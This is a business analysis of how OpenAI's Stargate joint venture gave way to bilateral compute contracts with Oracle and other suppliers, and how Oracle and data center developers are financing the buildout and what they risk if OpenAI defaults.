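Several people who had worked on the earlier plan left. Keith Heyde, who had run physical infrastructure and argued that OpenAI should have its own data centers, departed before the reorganization. In April, The Information reported that three executives who had helped launch Stargate had left or were about to: Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan. Bloomberg Government's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) reported that all three were joining Meta. Their departures prove little on their own, since Meta was also building data centers. But Baxtel's *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* describes Hoeschele as the leader of the joint venture. He was an OpenAI employee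 throughout, which fits the report that the venture had no staff of its own.

### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

The Financial Times reported in late April 2026 that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture and chosen large bilateral deals instead. One person involved in Stargate told the newspaper that the company had "sidelined first-party data centres", meaning ones it would own, according to Tom's Hardware. Another person involved in the buildout, apparently referring to the original plan, called it "a completely antiquated line right now", according to Newsquawk.

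The newspaper also reported that the original goal had been 20 data centers, but that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had argued for months over who would have ultimate control of them.

Some of the strongest complaints came from outside the original venture. After OpenAI paused its British project and Microsoft took over the lease OpenAI had planned in Narvik, Norway, a person familiar with Microsoft's decision said that some partners were "feeling let down and misled by OpenAI". Another source preferred Microsoft as a tenant because it was "more creditworthy". A third said that money is not unlimited, whatever Altman might say. OpenAI had blamed regulation and energy costs for the British pause, but Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said on the record that only OpenAI's financing environment had changed since the original commitments.

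Most of these people were anonymous, and some may have had an interest in the outcome. A landlord who has just lost OpenAI as a tenant is not a neutral judge of its reliability, and Narayan had to explain a canceled investment. But the central finding doesn't depend on them, because Catz and Goto had described an unfinished venture on the record in 2025, and The Information's own sources had described an empty one in February.

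OpenAI replied that Stargate was an umbrella term, and its executives said the guiding principle was still to build more compute. In its post of 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had met its 10 GW commitment and that its strategy "has not changed". OpenAI did not deny in these statements that the joint venture was over.

### "Abandoned" or "evolved"

"Abandoned" accurately describes the company announced in January 2025, though if anything the word overstates how much the partners had built. The sources disagree on whether the partners ever finished setting the company up. Catz said in June 2025 that Stargate was still in formation, while Brown and Jin wrote a month later of a "newly formed" company. By February 2026, it had nobody working for it and no data centers under way.

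The case for "evolved" is stronger from SoftBank's side. In February 2025 Goto said the priority was for Stargate to provide OpenAI with the data center services it needed, and in August he said he had no particular concerns about OpenAI also using other providers. SoftBank accepted OpenAI's wider definition that September. Its subsidiary later won the Milam County campus and, in August 2026, the far larger Ohio lease that Deutscher reported. SoftBank no longer led a shared company, but it kept a large share of the business, so it had little reason to call the change a failure.

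OpenAI's approach has also kept changing. By August 2026 it was reviving projects that would involve leasing whole facilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) described the Ohio deal, then still under negotiation, as a first step toward OpenAI controlling its own infrastructure instead of renting it. In about 18 months, OpenAI went from a joint venture to a failed attempt at ownership, then to cloud rental, and then partly back toward dedicated campuses. "Evolved" is a fair word for that, but the strategy "has not changed" only if the strategy is to get more compute by any available means.

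By the time OpenAI made its claim in April, Bloomberg was calling Stargate a "catchall brand" for the company's data center plans. Using the name this broadly makes the claim easier to meet than the original promise. If The Information and the Financial Times are right, the joint venture supplied none of the 10 GW.

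## The bilateral agreements that replaced it

The capacity OpenAI counted in April 2026 came from contracts with individual suppliers. Before January 2025, OpenAI could not have signed most of them directly, because Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft announced the end of that exclusivity the same day OpenAI and its partners launched the joint venture, according to Fortune's *What is the Stargate AI project* (2025). Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go to a rival only if Microsoft couldn't meet its needs. This change probably did more for OpenAI's supply of compute than the joint venture did.

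### The contract chain at Abilene

The eight buildings at Abilene belong to a joint venture between Crusoe, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, and the data center investor Primary Digital Infrastructure. OpenAI has no share in it. The partners started with $3.4 billion for a project of a little over 200 megawatts, as Crusoe (2024) announced three months before Stargate existed. In May 2025 they enlarged the venture to $15 billion and added six buildings to the first two, for a total of 1.2 gigawatts (Crusoe, 2025).

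That is about $12.5 billion per gigawatt, a quarter of the $50 billion the industry uses as a rule of thumb for a gigawatt of computing. Most of the difference is the cost of computers, which the buildings' owners don't buy.

Their tenant is Oracle. Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm that worked on the deal, wrote in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) that a single "Fortune 100 hyperscaler" (one of the largest cloud providers) had leased the entire campus long-term. The firm didn't name the tenant, but Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe signs $3.4bn joint venture with Blue Owl* had already identified it as Oracle, citing The Information. Oracle fills the buildings with racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems, which it began delivering in June 2025 and runs as part of its cloud service.

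OpenAI comes last in the chain. It pays Oracle to use the computers and owns neither the racks nor the buildings. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft was originally to stand between Oracle and OpenAI, so that it could remain OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider on paper. This arrangement became unnecessary once the exclusivity ended.

OpenAI pays Oracle, which pays Nvidia for machines and pays rent to Crusoe and its partners. Crusoe and its partners use the rent to repay the construction loans that JPMorgan Chase arranged. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would normally still owe the rent, which is why lenders cared so much that Oracle was the tenant.

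Oracle also risks holding leases that outlast its contract with OpenAI. The main contract, for sites beyond Abilene, lasts roughly five years. If Oracle has signed long leases at those sites too, it will need OpenAI to renew or another customer to take over.

The companies developing the sites vary by location. Oracle's fact sheet (2025) lists Vantage and VoltaGrid as its development partners in Shackelford County, Texas, and STACK Infrastructure and Orion Digital Infrastructure in New Mexico. Ownership of the chips may also start to vary. In October 2026, Oracle told investors that some customers would provide their own hardware or pay in advance, which reduces the cash Oracle needs upfront, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). EconoTimes doesn't say whether OpenAI is one of those customers.

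### What OpenAI owes Oracle, and when

In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it would buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years under their 4.5 GW agreement (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI*, 2025). If the payments were equal, OpenAI would owe $60 billion a year, or about $13 billion per gigawatt.

OpenAI expected the partnership, including Abilene, to run more than 2 million chips on more than 5 GW, or about 400,000 per gigawatt. At $13 billion per gigawatt, each chip would cost OpenAI about $33,000 a year, or a little under $4 an hour. The actual cost per chip will depend on which chips are used, since newer ones draw more power and do more work.

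Sources disagree about how quickly the payments will rise. The contract begins in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs contract to buy $300 billion worth of Oracle computing power*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Capacity's *OpenAI’s IPO is the largest compute procurement vehicle in corporate history* (2026) puts OpenAI's payments at $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031. The financial data company PitchBook uses the same figure in *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026) and warns that it exceeds OpenAI's projected net revenue for 2027.

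But another analysis from the same company, PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), puts OpenAI's committed spending on compute at $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028. OpenAI can't owe Oracle $60 billion in a year when its total compute commitments are $35 billion. The lower figure is more believable because most of the Oracle sites will still be unfinished in 2027 and Oracle's revenue will grow as they open, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $300B to Oracle in Risky Cloud Pact*.

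As a rough example, suppose an average of 1 GW of the new capacity is running in 2027, 3 GW in 2028, and all 4.5 GW from 2029 to 2031. OpenAI would get 17.5 gigawatt-years of computing over the five years. If it still paid $300 billion in total, each gigawatt-year would cost about $17 billion, compared with $13 billion if all 4.5 GW ran for all five years. At the higher price, OpenAI would owe about $17 billion in 2027, $51 billion in 2028 and $77 billion in each of the last three years.

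*Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026), a post on a markets blog, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at roughly $50 billion in October 2026. That would comfortably cover the first of those payments to Oracle but not the later ones, and Oracle is only one of several suppliers.

In 2025, *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more* put OpenAI's commitment to Oracle at a much lower $30 billion a year. That may describe an earlier or smaller version of the contract. OpenAI says the partnership exceeds $300 billion over five years, which averages more than $60 billion a year and supports the higher figure.

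The Oracle fact sheet also helps explain why the capacities OpenAI listed in September 2025 added up to more than the total it announced. OpenAI left the original Abilene campus out of the 5.5 GW it expected from its Oracle sites, while Oracle included it. Oracle's version makes more sense, because 4.5 GW plus Abilene's 1.2 GW is 5.7 GW, which is close to 5.5 GW. Adding the 1.5 GW planned at the two SoftBank sites gives about 7 GW, close to OpenAI's announced "nearly 7". Oracle's version also suggests that the Abilene expansion was part of the 4.5 GW agreement, so when OpenAI dropped the expansion, Oracle could supply the same amount elsewhere without a new contract.

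On 20 November 2026 Oracle said it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract. It said the Shackelford County campus had all its permits and that racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer system, would be handed over there within weeks. If that happens, the payments could realistically start in 2027. Oracle added that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong, but didn't say which reports it meant. Dina (2026) notes in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle posted the statement a minute after the American stock markets closed.

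### The other contracts for capacity

The contracts below give OpenAI working computers or, in Milam County, a data center to put them in.

| Supplier | Date | Size and term | Changes since signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 2025, in three parts | $22.4 billion, through 2029 | Enlarged twice, from $11.9 billion |
| Oracle | July 2025 | Up to 4.5 GW, about $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027 | Abilene expansion dropped, with no announced cut to the total |
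| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services | No announced cut |
| Amazon | November 2025 | $38 billion over seven years | Enlarged in early 2026, when OpenAI added 2 GW |
| Cerebras | December 2025, announced in January 2026 | 750 megawatts, in stages through 2028 | Reported value up from over $10 billion to over $20 billion, with an option on 1.25 GW more |
| SB Energy (Milam County, Texas) | January 2026 | About 1 GW, leased | No announced cut |

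None of these contracts has shrunk, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, and several have grown.

OpenAI signed the Microsoft contract as part of a wider renegotiation, in which Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI could then buy from anyone, and it signed with Amazon within a week. According to the investor Tunguz, all the capacity in the original Amazon agreement was due online by the end of 2026, with room to expand afterward. At Oracle's average price, that agreement's $38 billion over seven years would pay for only about 0.4 GW. The 2 GW that OpenAI added from Amazon in early 2026 must therefore have come mostly from a bigger deal.

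Amazon had also become an investor. It promised $50 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in early 2026 but paid only $15 billion up front, according to Peers in *OpenAI’s Fundraising; The (Dismal) IPO Class of 2021*.

Cerebras makes very large chips designed to answer users' requests quickly. In January 2026, Bloomberg's sources valued its deal with OpenAI at more than $10 billion. Three months later, when Cerebras filed to go public, it valued the same 750 megawatts at more than $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Either the first estimate was low or the terms had changed. OpenAI can add 1.25 gigawatts through 2030 and has lent Cerebras $1 billion.

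OpenAI also received warrants to buy up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares. These could give it as much as 10% of the company, and it can earn a good part of that stake without spending the full $20 billion, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026). Cerebras had revenue of nearly $510 million in 2025, so a customer offering about 40 times that amount had a lot of bargaining power.

SiliconANGLE dates the Cerebras agreement to December 2025. If that's right, OpenAI's total for the end of 2025 should include the agreement's 750 MW, but it would still be well short of 10 GW.

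The contracts in the table can also account for the 10 GW that OpenAI claimed. Abilene provides 1.2 GW, the Oracle agreement 4.5 GW, Amazon's addition 2 GW, Milam County about 1 GW and Cerebras 0.75 GW, for a total of about 9.5 GW. CoreWeave's contracts and the original Amazon agreement are given in dollars, but at Oracle's average price per gigawatt they would add about 0.7 GW, bringing the total to a little over 10 GW.

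The match is this close partly by luck, because prices differ between suppliers and some of these figures may be IT power while others are facility power. But it makes the April claim more believable, because OpenAI could have reached 10 GW without counting any chip agreements. It also suggests that OpenAI left out most of what it buys from Microsoft, since $250 billion of cloud services would probably have taken the total well past 10 GW. Oracle accounts for more than half of the reconstructed total.

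### The chip agreements

OpenAI's agreements with chipmakers have bigger numbers and are less firm.

| Supplier | Date | Size | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | September 2025 | 10 GW | First systems due in the second half of 2026, with Nvidia intending to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI |
| AMD | October 2025 | 6 GW | First 1 GW to start in the second half of 2026 |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 GW | Chips that OpenAI designs and Broadcom helps develop, due by the end of 2029 |

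These agreements add up to 26 GW of chips, and OpenAI has to find buildings and power for them separately. OpenAI said Nvidia would invest in stages, "as the new NVIDIA systems are deployed", so slower construction would mean slower funding.

Chips also make up a large part of the dollar value of OpenAI's commitments. Tunguz put OpenAI's commitments to seven suppliers between 2025 and 2035 at $1.15 trillion. The contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave account for about $610 billion of that, which leaves $540 billion for chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

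OpenAI's accounts show a smaller total of about $665 billion in purchase commitments as of 31 March 2026, mostly for renting data centers and chips, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. That is fairly close to the value of the cloud contracts alone. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI is firmly bound to pay for the cloud services but has much more freedom over how many chips it buys.

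### Abilene, Britain and Norway

OpenAI has said that its partnerships preserve "flexibility as technology and demand evolve". In spring 2026 it used that flexibility to step back from three sites in about six weeks, two of which went to Microsoft.

OpenAI and Oracle dropped a planned expansion next to the Abilene campus in early March 2026 after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Meta then considered leasing the site from Crusoe, with help from Nvidia. On 27 March Crusoe announced that it would build there for Microsoft instead.

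Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said the company had considered expanding further but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations" (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). His statement is compatible with Bloomberg's account because he explained where the capacity would go, while Bloomberg's sources explained why the talks had failed.

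It is still odd that OpenAI gave up space beside its most advanced campus a few weeks before announcing that it needed more compute, faster. One reason may be that the expansion would not have been quick. For Microsoft's version, Crusoe still had to build two buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant. When it is finished, the two tenants' campuses will have a combined ten buildings and 2.1 gigawatts.

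On 9 April OpenAI paused Stargate UK, which it had announced the previous September with Nvidia and Nscale, a British company that builds and rents out AI data centers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), the project was meant to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain, especially for customers whose work must stay under British jurisdiction. OpenAI said it would go ahead with the project once regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment.

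The British government disputed this, and its AI minister blamed OpenAI's finances. A government spokesperson cited more than £100 billion of private investment in British AI since the government took office, according to Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*. A critic quoted in the same article faulted the government for years of indecision over copyright and AI training, but wondered whether copyright was OpenAI's real reason or "a convenient excuse".

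Verdict reported that the government had recently withdrawn a proposal to let AI developers use copyrighted material unless its owners opted out. So the minister was probably wrong to say that only OpenAI's financing had changed. But copyright law mainly affects how companies train models, and Stargate UK was meant for running finished ones. Energy costs are also a weak explanation, because British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, and the government was planning to reduce them in its AI Growth Zones from 2027. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was cutting back ambitious spending plans before selling shares to the public, which fits the timing better.

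The Norwegian project, near Narvik, also involved Nscale. OpenAI and Nscale failed to agree on terms, and Microsoft took the site. *Capacity* treats the British pause and the loss of the Norwegian site as evidence that energy limits where OpenAI can build. Energy may partly explain the British pause, but it can't explain the loss of the Norwegian site, because Microsoft was willing to use the same site and the same power.

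Some partners complained to the Financial Times that OpenAI had misled them. Tom's Hardware said the newspaper's reporting raised doubts about OpenAI's reliability, but considered leasing sensible for a company that was burning cash and had reportedly missed internal revenue targets. The partners may have had good reason to feel let down, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have broken a contract in any of the three cases. It had called the Abilene expansion "potential", never reached terms in Norway, and, according to Verdict, was still in commercial talks with Nscale after the pause in Britain.

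These cases show how easily OpenAI could leave before signing, but they are little evidence of what would happen if it wanted to leave afterward. Data centers were also scarce at the time. Crusoe found a new tenant for its Texas site in three weeks, and the Norwegian site got a new one quickly too. If demand for data centers fell, a landlord in the same position could lose much more, and would probably want a firmer commitment from OpenAI before starting work.

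### The two arrangements compared

The bilateral agreements were much faster than the joint venture, which had no data centers under development a year after its launch. OpenAI and Oracle agreed on 4.5 GW of capacity within six months. Some of that speed came from using projects that others had already started. Crusoe began construction at Abilene in June 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced Stargate.

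The bilateral agreements with suppliers also spared OpenAI the cost of construction. OpenAI would reportedly have had to put $19 billion into the joint venture. Under the agreements, its capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was only $46 million, according to The Next Web.

OpenAI will pay Oracle about $67 billion for each gigawatt over the life of the contract, about a third more than the $50 billion it costs to build one. The difference has to cover electricity, staff, interest and Oracle's profit. A joint venture would have had most of the same expenses, but OpenAI would have received a share of the profit and would still have owned part of the buildings after five years. The chips would be old by then, but the buildings and their power connections might still be very valuable.

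Control is harder to compare because the venture's partners never settled who had it. Separate contracts let OpenAI negotiate for the control it wants at each site. It controls the design in Milam County, while Oracle runs the computers at Abilene. OpenAI has no say over the lease between Oracle and the owners of the buildings, or over how they pay for the work.

The bilateral agreements are probably harder to cancel than the venture's plan. The venture's $500 billion was only a plan, to be carried out one data center at a time, so the partners could have stopped after the first few if demand had disappointed. PitchBook says OpenAI's current commitments "do not flex downward", even though its revenue could fall. The full contracts are not public, so they may contain ways out. Oracle might also accept lower payments rather than lose its largest customer. But OpenAI can't count on that, and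 every gigawatt it secured to reach its April milestone added to what it may have to pay for.

OpenAI also relies on competitors. In 2024 Microsoft added OpenAI to the list of competitors in its annual report, according to Newsfilter. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI. Amazon sells its own AI models and has built a campus for Anthropic. OpenAI also rents computing from Google, whose Gemini models compete directly with ChatGPT. When chips are scarce, any of these companies could favor its own products. OpenAI named Microsoft as a risk in disclosures to investors.

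Having several suppliers lets OpenAI take new business elsewhere when a contract ends. The suppliers also need OpenAI. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle equals about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog, and Cerebras has agreed not to sell certain products and services to some of OpenAI's named competitors.

Having more chip suppliers doesn't protect OpenAI against every shortage, because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras. OpenAI told investors that a regional conflict affecting TSMC could cause "severe disruptions" to its supply.

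## How the building is paid for

OpenAI's suppliers are spending tens of billions of dollars on its data centers, while OpenAI itself is spending little. On 31 March 2026 it had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, and its capital spending for the quarter was $46 million, according to The Next Web, which cites The Information's review of its financial statements. Salesforce, a software company, spent more. Oracle's results imply that it spent about $28 billion in the quarter to August 2026, roughly 600 times as much as OpenAI.

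OpenAI has committed to about $665 billion of purchases. Oracle and the developers use commitments like these to borrow money, so they owe most of the debt behind Stargate.

### Why OpenAI's accounts look light

A company that borrows money records the debt on its balance sheet immediately, because it has already received the money and must repay it whatever happens. A purchase commitment is a promise to pay for something the supplier has not yet delivered, so accountants normally leave it off the balance sheet and describe it in the notes.

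Suppose OpenAI signs a five-year contract for 1 GW at Oracle's average price of about $13 billion a year. Signing commits it to $65 billion but doesn't change its balance sheet. Two years later the computers are ready, and after a month of use Oracle sends a bill for about $1.1 billion. OpenAI then records an expense and owes money for the first time. After a year of service it has paid $13 billion, and the other $52 billion is still off the balance sheet. If OpenAI had instead borrowed $50 billion to build the same capacity itself, the full debt would have been on its balance sheet before the data center served any users.

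The timing can vary. Some contracts require payment in advance, and under "take-or-pay" terms a customer owes a minimum amount even if it leaves the computers idle. OpenAI has not published its terms. With a lease, though, the tenant records the liability when it gets the use of the building, so the campus in Milam County, Texas, should add a good deal to OpenAI's lease liabilities when it opens.

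The Next Web's description of the $665 billion as "hiding off the books" is too strong, because The Information got the figure from OpenAI's financial statements and the accounting is normal for cloud contracts. But an investor can infer almost nothing from "zero debt" about how much OpenAI has to pay. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2030 (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*). Some of the $665 billion probably falls due after 2030, but OpenAI seems to have already committed most of its planned spending.

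The accounts also show that OpenAI's owners and suppliers overlap closely. About 72% of OpenAI's cost of revenue goes to related parties such as Microsoft. In 2025 it paid Microsoft $17.2 billion for computing, according to leaked figures cited in *OpenAI*, a PitchBook research note (Rolfes, 2026). An investor can't assume that a supplier with no stake in OpenAI would charge it the same prices.

### Oracle's borrowing

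Oracle buys the computers before OpenAI pays to use them, which has left it short of cash. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026) that Oracle's was negative $23.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended on 31 May 2026, after its capital spending rose 162% to $55.7 billion.

Oracle's annual report (2026) shows that the value of its property and equipment more than doubled in a year, from $43.5 billion to $100 billion. Its debt rose from about $93 billion to $129.5 billion, and the last of it is due in 2066.

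Oracle can point to its backlog of contracted future revenue, which it reported as $664 billion in September 2026 (Oracle 2026). That is almost exactly the size of OpenAI's purchase commitments, but the match is a coincidence, since Oracle has other customers and OpenAI has other suppliers. Parameter attributed more than half of an earlier $638 billion backlog to one agreement with OpenAI. That share is larger than the $300 billion contract, so the estimate may also include Abilene.

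A backlog doesn't pay for chips, so Oracle has raised about $88 billion from investors since June 2025.

| Period | What Oracle sold | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 to May 2026 | Debt | $43 billion | Various |
| June 2025 to May 2026 | Preferred shares that later convert to common shares | $5 billion | 6.50% dividend |
| June to August 2026 | Common shares, sold gradually on the market | $20 billion | Market prices |
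| November 2026 | Common shares | $10 billion | $116 a share |
| November 2026 | Notes, due between 2029 and 2046 | $10 billion | 7.000% to 8.650% interest |

The November terms were expensive. According to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes for Nov. 4* (2026), Oracle sold the shares for 11.2% less than their closing price on 30 October. The notes came in five parts, with interest rates rising from 7% on the $2 billion due in 2029 to 8.65% on the $1.5 billion due in 2046.

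The average rate is about 7.8%, so these notes will cost Oracle roughly $780 million a year. In the previous fiscal year it paid $4.6 billion in interest on debt that averaged about $111 billion, or a little over 4%. Some of the increase may reflect higher interest rates generally, since much of the older debt was issued when rates were lower. Still, 7% for three years is a lot for a company that says it prioritizes keeping its investment-grade credit rating.

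Oracle is also asking its customers to cover more of the cost. It expects capital spending of up to $95 billion in the current fiscal year, of which customers would repay up to $25 billion, according to The Standard's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates raising worries over growing debt*. TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines* (2026) reports that customers have prepaid for or will supply $75 billion of hardware. Most of Oracle's latest contracts work this way, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

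In the quarter to August, Oracle's operations brought in $23 billion of cash on $6.7 billion of operating income, and advance payments probably explain much of the gap. Free cash flow was still negative $5 billion. If future contracts require OpenAI to prepay or to buy its own chips, some of the cost will move back onto OpenAI's accounts.

### The loans for the buildings

Oracle's debt pays mostly for computers and for its other businesses. The developers borrow separately to build the data centers, usually through a company set up for a single campus. The largest loan package is $38 billion for the Vantage campuses in Shackelford County, Texas, and Port Washington, Wisconsin, which Oracle is to lease for OpenAI's work. JPMorgan Chase and Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group, a Japanese bank, led the lending.

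With this kind of loan, the banks agree to lend up to a maximum amount. The developer usually puts in its own money first, then draws on the loan in stages, often monthly, as an engineer confirms that the builders have finished the work. Because there is no rent yet, the developer either pays the interest during construction from a reserve or adds it to the loan.

When a building is ready, the tenant accepts it and starts paying rent. The rent first covers operating costs, then interest and principal, and the developer keeps anything left over. Construction loans tend to be short, so many developers replace them with long-term debt once the tenant has moved in. The building and the lease secure the loans. After a default, lenders can normally take over the campus but can't claim the developer's other property.

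Delays cost money even if nobody cancels anything. Suppose a developer has drawn $10 billion at 7% and the building opens six months late. The extra interest is $350 million, and the rent that should have paid for it also arrives six months late. This risk lasts for years at the Texas campus, where Vantage plans ten data centers and expects to finish the last at the end of 2028.

At the Michigan campus, the developer Related Digital and funds affiliated with the investment firm Blackstone are providing the equity, according to Oracle. Funds managed by PIMCO, a large bond investor, are the main buyers of the project's long-term, fixed-rate debt. Interest payments on that debt won't increase if rates rise, and the developer won't need to find a new lender as soon as construction ends.

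The New Mexico and Michigan campuses together probably still need about $40 billion, not counting chips. At Abilene's cost of about $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the four newer Oracle campuses would cost about $86 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of their size. The Texas and Wisconsin loans cover $38 billion of that, and Vantage may have added several billion of its own.

Raising this much money is hard partly because so many of the loans depend on Oracle. If Oracle is the tenant at every site, a bank's loans to several developers in different states could all go bad for the same reason. Banks limit how much of any one risk they hold, so they try to sell most of a large loan to other lenders, a process called syndication. Until they do, they have less room to finance the next campus.

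For Texas and Wisconsin, this had mostly worked by April 2026, when the banks reportedly had less than $1 billion of the $38 billion left to sell. But in June Oracle's annual report still listed lenders' concentration limits as something that could raise its borrowing costs or cut off its access to debt. Turning to PIMCO in Michigan is one way around those limits, because bond funds can take on risk that banks have no room for.

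TechRepublic, citing the Financial Times, reports that Oracle could also have to post more than $7 billion of collateral in Wisconsin, under rules that protect other electricity customers from the costs of serving very large power users. Oracle is challenging the requirement. The collateral would tie up cash or credit that Oracle could use elsewhere, although it isn't spending.

### What happens if OpenAI pays late or cancels

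At a site like Shackelford County, Oracle would take the first loss. If OpenAI's payments reach $60 billion a year, paying three months late would leave Oracle waiting for $15 billion, about half the cash it had in May 2026. Oracle would still have to pay its rent, staff, electricity and interest. It could probably manage one such delay with its cash or a few months of borrowing, and the developers and their banks might not notice. Oracle would also have some leverage, since it runs the computers and could presumably shut OpenAI out of them if the contract allows that.

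If OpenAI canceled or couldn't pay, Oracle would need another customer. Oracle warns in its annual report that if an important customer fails to pay, it could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space" without the revenue to match. The report also says that Oracle's leases typically do not match the length or pricing of its customer contracts, so Oracle could be left with long leases after OpenAI has gone.

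The size of the loss would depend on the rental market. If Oracle found new customers for all of OpenAI's capacity but had to charge 30% less, it would lose $18 billion a year, compared with operating income of $20.6 billion in fiscal 2026. Oracle expects to be much larger by the time these payments peak, so it might survive that, but most of the profit it expects from the buildout would be gone. The discount might also have to be larger than 30%, because if OpenAI failed, other AI companies would probably be cutting back too, just when Oracle was trying to rent out several gigawatts.

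Oracle would have good reason to keep paying the developers. The building accounts for only about a quarter of the cost of a finished data center, so giving one up to save on rent would leave Oracle with computers that cost far more than the building and nowhere to run them. Oracle could also afford the rent for some time, since its operating income in fiscal 2026 was about four and a half times its interest bill.

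Oracle would probably suffer a credit downgrade well before it missed a rent payment. It warns that a downgrade could make borrowing more expensive, affect the terms or availability of data center leases, and force it to post more collateral. It would face these costs while already short of money from OpenAI.

The developers have much less protection. A company whose only income is Oracle's rent on one campus would soon miss its loan payments if Oracle stopped paying. The developer and its partners would lose their equity first. The banks could then take over the campus and sell it or find a new tenant. They would lose money only if the campus was worth less than the outstanding loan. A slump would make that more likely, though a good power connection would help the site hold its value. Chips lose value much faster than buildings, but Oracle bears most of that risk at these sites.

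Canceling during construction could be messier, because a half-built data center earns no rent and is hard to sell, and the lenders could stop paying out the rest of the loan. Problems may also start with a company in the middle of the chain, such as Oracle. In September 2026 a source said that Oracle had declared force majeure on a data center project because of power delays, according to a headline carried by BNN Bloomberg, which covers the November sale in *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026). Force majeure is a clause that excuses a company from its obligations when something outside its control interferes. A developer with a loan to repay can't assume that even a creditworthy tenant will start paying on the original date.

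When OpenAI leases directly from a developer, there is no cloud provider to absorb a missed payment. In Ohio, Nvidia's guarantee covers part of that risk.

### Whether Oracle has the money

Roytburg (2026) warned in February that Oracle had "already borrowed, already built" without waiting to see whether OpenAI could raise its next round. Oracle had just publicly vouched for OpenAI's ability to raise funds, and Roytburg wrote that investors hear desperation in such statements. OpenAI then raised the money. But by late October Oracle's shares had fallen by about a third over the year, and analysts expected its free cash flow to stay negative into fiscal 2029.

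Oracle answered these worries at an investor day in Las Vegas on 28 October. It said capital spending would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027. It promised free cash flow of at least $30 billion for fiscal 2029. It also said it would raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing through fiscal 2030, half in shares and half in debt. Its shares rose almost 11% that day, and five days later it set the terms for the whole $20 billion.

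On 20 November Oracle said on its website and on X that its OpenAI contract was fully funded. It called the November sale its "final capital raise" and said it was the first of the large cloud providers to be "fully funded for this investment cycle". Oracle said financing from its suppliers was already in place and any further talks with them were "just additional options". This time investors seemed reassured, and the shares rose as much as 3.3% after hours, Dina notes.

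The claim is plausible on Oracle's published figures. Oracle had about $31 billion of cash at the end of May and has since raised $40 billion. Dividends at the current rate would take about $9 billion before December 2027, when Oracle expects cash to start coming in. That leaves about $62 billion to cover six quarters of negative free cash flow. Oracle used $5 billion in the first quarter, so it could use about $11 billion in each of the next five, provided it can refinance old debt that falls due.

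Oracle's ability to pay for construction depends heavily on its customers. If its capital spending reaches the full $95 billion this fiscal year, it will average about $22 billion in each of the remaining three quarters. Oracle's operations generated an average of $8 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026. At that rate, it would spend $14 billion more than it generated each quarter and run out of money in about a year. To avoid this, Oracle needs more of the growth and advance payments that lifted its operating cash flow to $23 billion in the latest quarter, or more time to pay its suppliers.

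"Fully funded" also covers less than it seems to. The $20 billion limit excludes refinancing, and Oracle also relies on supplier credit. The developers' loans are not Oracle's debt, though Oracle's rent will repay them. Oracle could have enough money to build for OpenAI and still be at risk if OpenAI doesn't pay. Its forecast of positive free cash flow from December 2027 presumably assumes that OpenAI will be paying by then.

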